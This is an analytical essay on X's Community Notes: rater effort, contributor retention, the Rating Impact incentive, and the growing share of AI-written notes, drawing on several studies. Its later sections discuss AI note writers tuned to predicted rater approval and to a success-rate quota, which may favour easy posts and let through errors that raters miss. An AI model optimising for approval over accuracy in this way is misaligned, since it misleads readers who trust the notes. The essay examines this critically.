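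Raters can also skip any note they don't want to check, unlike a contractor, who has to pick an answer and may guess. Skipping a note adds no wrong label, but it can leave a false claim uncorrected. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, tested whether raters avoid difficult claims. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines with at least one proposed note, and asked 382 people on Prolific how hard the claims would be to check.

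A note appeared on 9.3% of the posts that people judged easiest to check, but on 5.0% of those they judged hardest. Volunteers proposed as many notes for hard claims as for easy ones, but the best-supported note on the hardest posts received about 25 fewer ratings than the best-supported note on the easiest. Notes on hard claims did not get more "not helpful" ratings, so raters seem to have skipped them rather than disagreed with them. People also found the hard claims more believable, so corrections were missing most often from the posts most likely to mislead readers.

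This is the most direct evidence on raters' effort, but it isn't conclusive. The survey participants agreed very little about which claims were hard, although such noise usually weakens a measured relationship rather than creating one. Notes on hard claims also cited slightly fewer sources, so some may have deserved less support. A rater may also skip a claim about vaccines because she feels unqualified to judge it rather than to save effort.

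### Why writers stay or leave

In a typical month, about 40,000 people write a note, and 605,000 write or rate one. Since 2024, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes. New authors are leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% of those who started in the second half.

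Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether authors give up because X never shows their notes. They compared first-time authors whose notes scored just above 0.4, the threshold for being shown, with those whose notes scored just below it. Notes this close to the threshold should be similar in quality, so any difference in what the authors did next should come from having a note shown.

About 69% of authors whose first note scored just below the threshold wrote another. Having the first note shown raised this share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the effect could be large or nonexistent. The effect is hard to measure partly because scores change as ratings arrive, so X had shown some of the notes below the threshold for a while. The researchers adjusted for this and left out the notes closest to 0.4.

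In May 2025, X accidentally stopped showing notes for a short time, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Many people kept contributing, either because they hadn't noticed or because they had other reasons to take part.

X's chatbot, Grok, may have drawn some volunteers away. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite Zhou and Hou (2026), who found that engagement with Community Notes fell when X introduced Grok. A user who doubts a post can now ask Grok about it instead of waiting for volunteers. These questions also help Community Notes, because X uses them to choose posts for the AI writers to examine.

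### A reward for matching the verdict

Raters have one incentive, a score called Rating Impact that X introduced in September 2022. It rises when a person's rating matches the note's final verdict and falls when it doesn't. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. The algorithm also removes raters who disagree with the verdicts too often.

Rating Impact rewards raters for agreeing with the verdict on a note by giving them permission to write notes. It should discourage random clicking but, like other rewards for agreement, it can also discourage honesty. A rater who thinks a note is helpful but expects the opposite verdict is more likely to earn the reward by rating it "not helpful", or by skipping it and rating a note with a more obvious verdict.

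Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs of this in ratings from before and after 1 October 2022. The algorithm divides raters into a larger and a smaller group by viewpoint, and the smaller group's share fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of the smaller group's ratings that went to notes on controversial topics also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's.

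These changes make it plausible that people had started to rate with the verdict in mind, but other events could also explain them. Elon Musk took over Twitter that October, the company opened the system to many more people, and in November it began to show notes directly under posts. It also relaxed its standard for "helpful" around the same time. Rating Impact applied to everyone, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. Established raters shifted slightly more than newcomers, which suggests that new arrivals don't fully explain the changes. But a weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people had become fairer.

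Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable from their usual generosity and viewpoint. This would remove the reward for conformity, because a person's weight wouldn't depend on agreeing with the verdict. In a test on past data, the method reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%. However, someone who always supports one side is also predictable, and predicting ratings better doesn't show that they are right.

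X's algorithm may withhold helpful notes even when raters are honest. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. It made few mistakes when every rater judged every note and opinions were not polarised. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it withheld more than 40% of helpful notes in every condition they tried. It did worse when raters varied widely in generosity or mostly rated notes from their own side. A small minority of raters could also keep good notes from appearing by deliberately marking them down. The simulations assume that each note has one true level of helpfulness, which is doubtful for disputed subjects.

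### How raters judge AI-written notes

AI writers spread quickly. By 18 November 2025, one had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any other contributor (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). In the early months, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator.

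For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X for three months from November 2025. It searched the web and X for evidence about a post, decided whether the post needed a note, and wrote one if so. Li and Bakker used about 108,000 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts.

Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning raters favoured them by a similar margin. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters were more likely to praise the AI notes for good sources and neutral language. But when they criticised an AI note, they called it unnecessary 37% of the time, compared with 26% for human notes. This was often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

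Although the AI notes had better ratings, X showed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18). This supports their explanation that X showed a smaller share of the AI notes because they arrived later, though Li and Bakker were testing a system they had built.

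R Street's study seems to contradict Li and Bakker's. It finds that X showed 18.0% of the notes written by 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026, but only 8.9% of human notes. Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of posts. X also showed 18.0% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's study, which were on posts that users had flagged. People can write about any post, including ones that few others see or care about. They also write notes arguing that a post is "not misleading", which X doesn't display, but leaving out these notes (17.6% of human notes) would raise the human rate to at most 10.8%. Together, the two studies suggest that AI writers choose promising posts and write notes that raters like at least as much as human ones, but not that their notes are twice as good.

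### Whether AI makes ratings go further

R Street calculates that X needed 304 ratings for each AI note it showed and 908 for each human one. Miller and colleagues, who run the largest AI writer, similarly report that their Community Writer produced 52% of all helpful notes in June 2026 while using only 22% of ratings. X now shows 86% more notes a day than it did just before AI writers arrived.

The writer saves ratings in three ways:

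1. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and the writer skips most of the others.
2. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike.
3. Software checks the incoming ratings every minute and can delete a failing note after as few as three.

X also bases each AI writer's daily quota on its success rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the total. A writer with a 10% success rate can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Human writers can't submit new notes if at least three of their five most recent ones were classed as not helpful, according to Alimohammadi and colleagues. That rule doesn't count notes that use up ratings without reaching a verdict, but such notes lower an AI writer's success rate and can reduce its quota.

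The optimistic view is that people now get more corrections for the same amount of work. In the June figures, the Community Writer produced nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as everyone else. The total number of helpful notes was about 62% higher than it would have been if everyone else's notes had received all the ratings and succeeded at their usual rate, so most of the 86% growth may have needed no extra ratings.

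Miller and colleagues also suggest that people enjoy rating notes that later appear, which could encourage them to keep rating. By their measure, a rating had a 29% chance of contributing to a helpful note when the note came from the Community Writer, compared with 17% when it came from X's best-performing human writers. They did not test whether this higher chance keeps raters active.

The pessimistic view is that the whole system still depends on a limited number of unpaid people. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues track the number of active raters over time. A 38% fall in ratings would cancel out the Community Writer's contribution, based on the June figures.

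AI may also discourage human writers. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues infer that people were satisfied with the AI's note and saw no need to write another. But when the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, so some people might have written a note if it hadn't written one first. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month had already fallen by 8.4% in 2025, although AI wrote few notes for most of that year. R Street found that people kept writing a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month until March 2026, so AI had not driven them out by then.

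The savings may also mean that difficult claims get less attention. An AI writer protects its quota by choosing posts on which raters will agree quickly. This discourages it from choosing a believable falsehood that takes 20 minutes to check, and Wack and colleagues' results suggest that such claims already get too few ratings. R Street's findings are somewhat reassuring, because in every main topic, including politics (15.8% against 5.7%), AI notes were more likely than human ones to appear. But the AI writers may have picked the least divisive political posts. X could check this by reporting results separately for claims that are hard to verify.

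### Whether helpful notes are accurate

The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true, so a correct note will score badly if one side rejects it. A wrong note will score well if both sides like it, so the system works only if people who disagree about politics are also unlikely to make the same mistake about the facts. Raters are most likely to share a mistake when a note is well written, has impressive sources and takes a long time to check.

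Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite the best evidence in the system's favour, a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. Those notes predate the AI writers and cover a subject with plenty of published research. Li and Bakker measured helpfulness, not accuracy, though they found that critical raters called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24% against 23%) and that the AI cited somewhat more reliable sources. But raters may miss errors in notes they haven't checked, and a writer can misreport a good source.

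The AI writers' training makes independent checks more important. Miller and colleagues trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had found helpful, and they use predictions of helpfulness to decide which drafts to submit. One filter compares a note's claims about pictures and videos with the sources it cites. The other main filters select notes that raters are predicted to like, so they could let through errors that raters tend to miss.

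Rating Impact may also reward people for approving AI notes without reading them. In R Street's data, 88.8% of the AI notes that received a verdict were judged helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. X labels AI notes, so a rater who marked them all "helpful" would match the verdict about nine times in ten. Buyers face the same problem when they pay people to check an accurate AI. Raters don't approve everything, and they often call AI notes unnecessary, but they can do that without checking any facts when, for example, the post is a joke.

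Independent experts could measure the accuracy of visible notes directly, without knowing who or what had written them. If 97% of human notes and 93% of AI notes were accurate, checking about 460 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The sample should include plenty of notes on claims that are hard to check, because raters are most likely to skip those notes or judge them by appearance.
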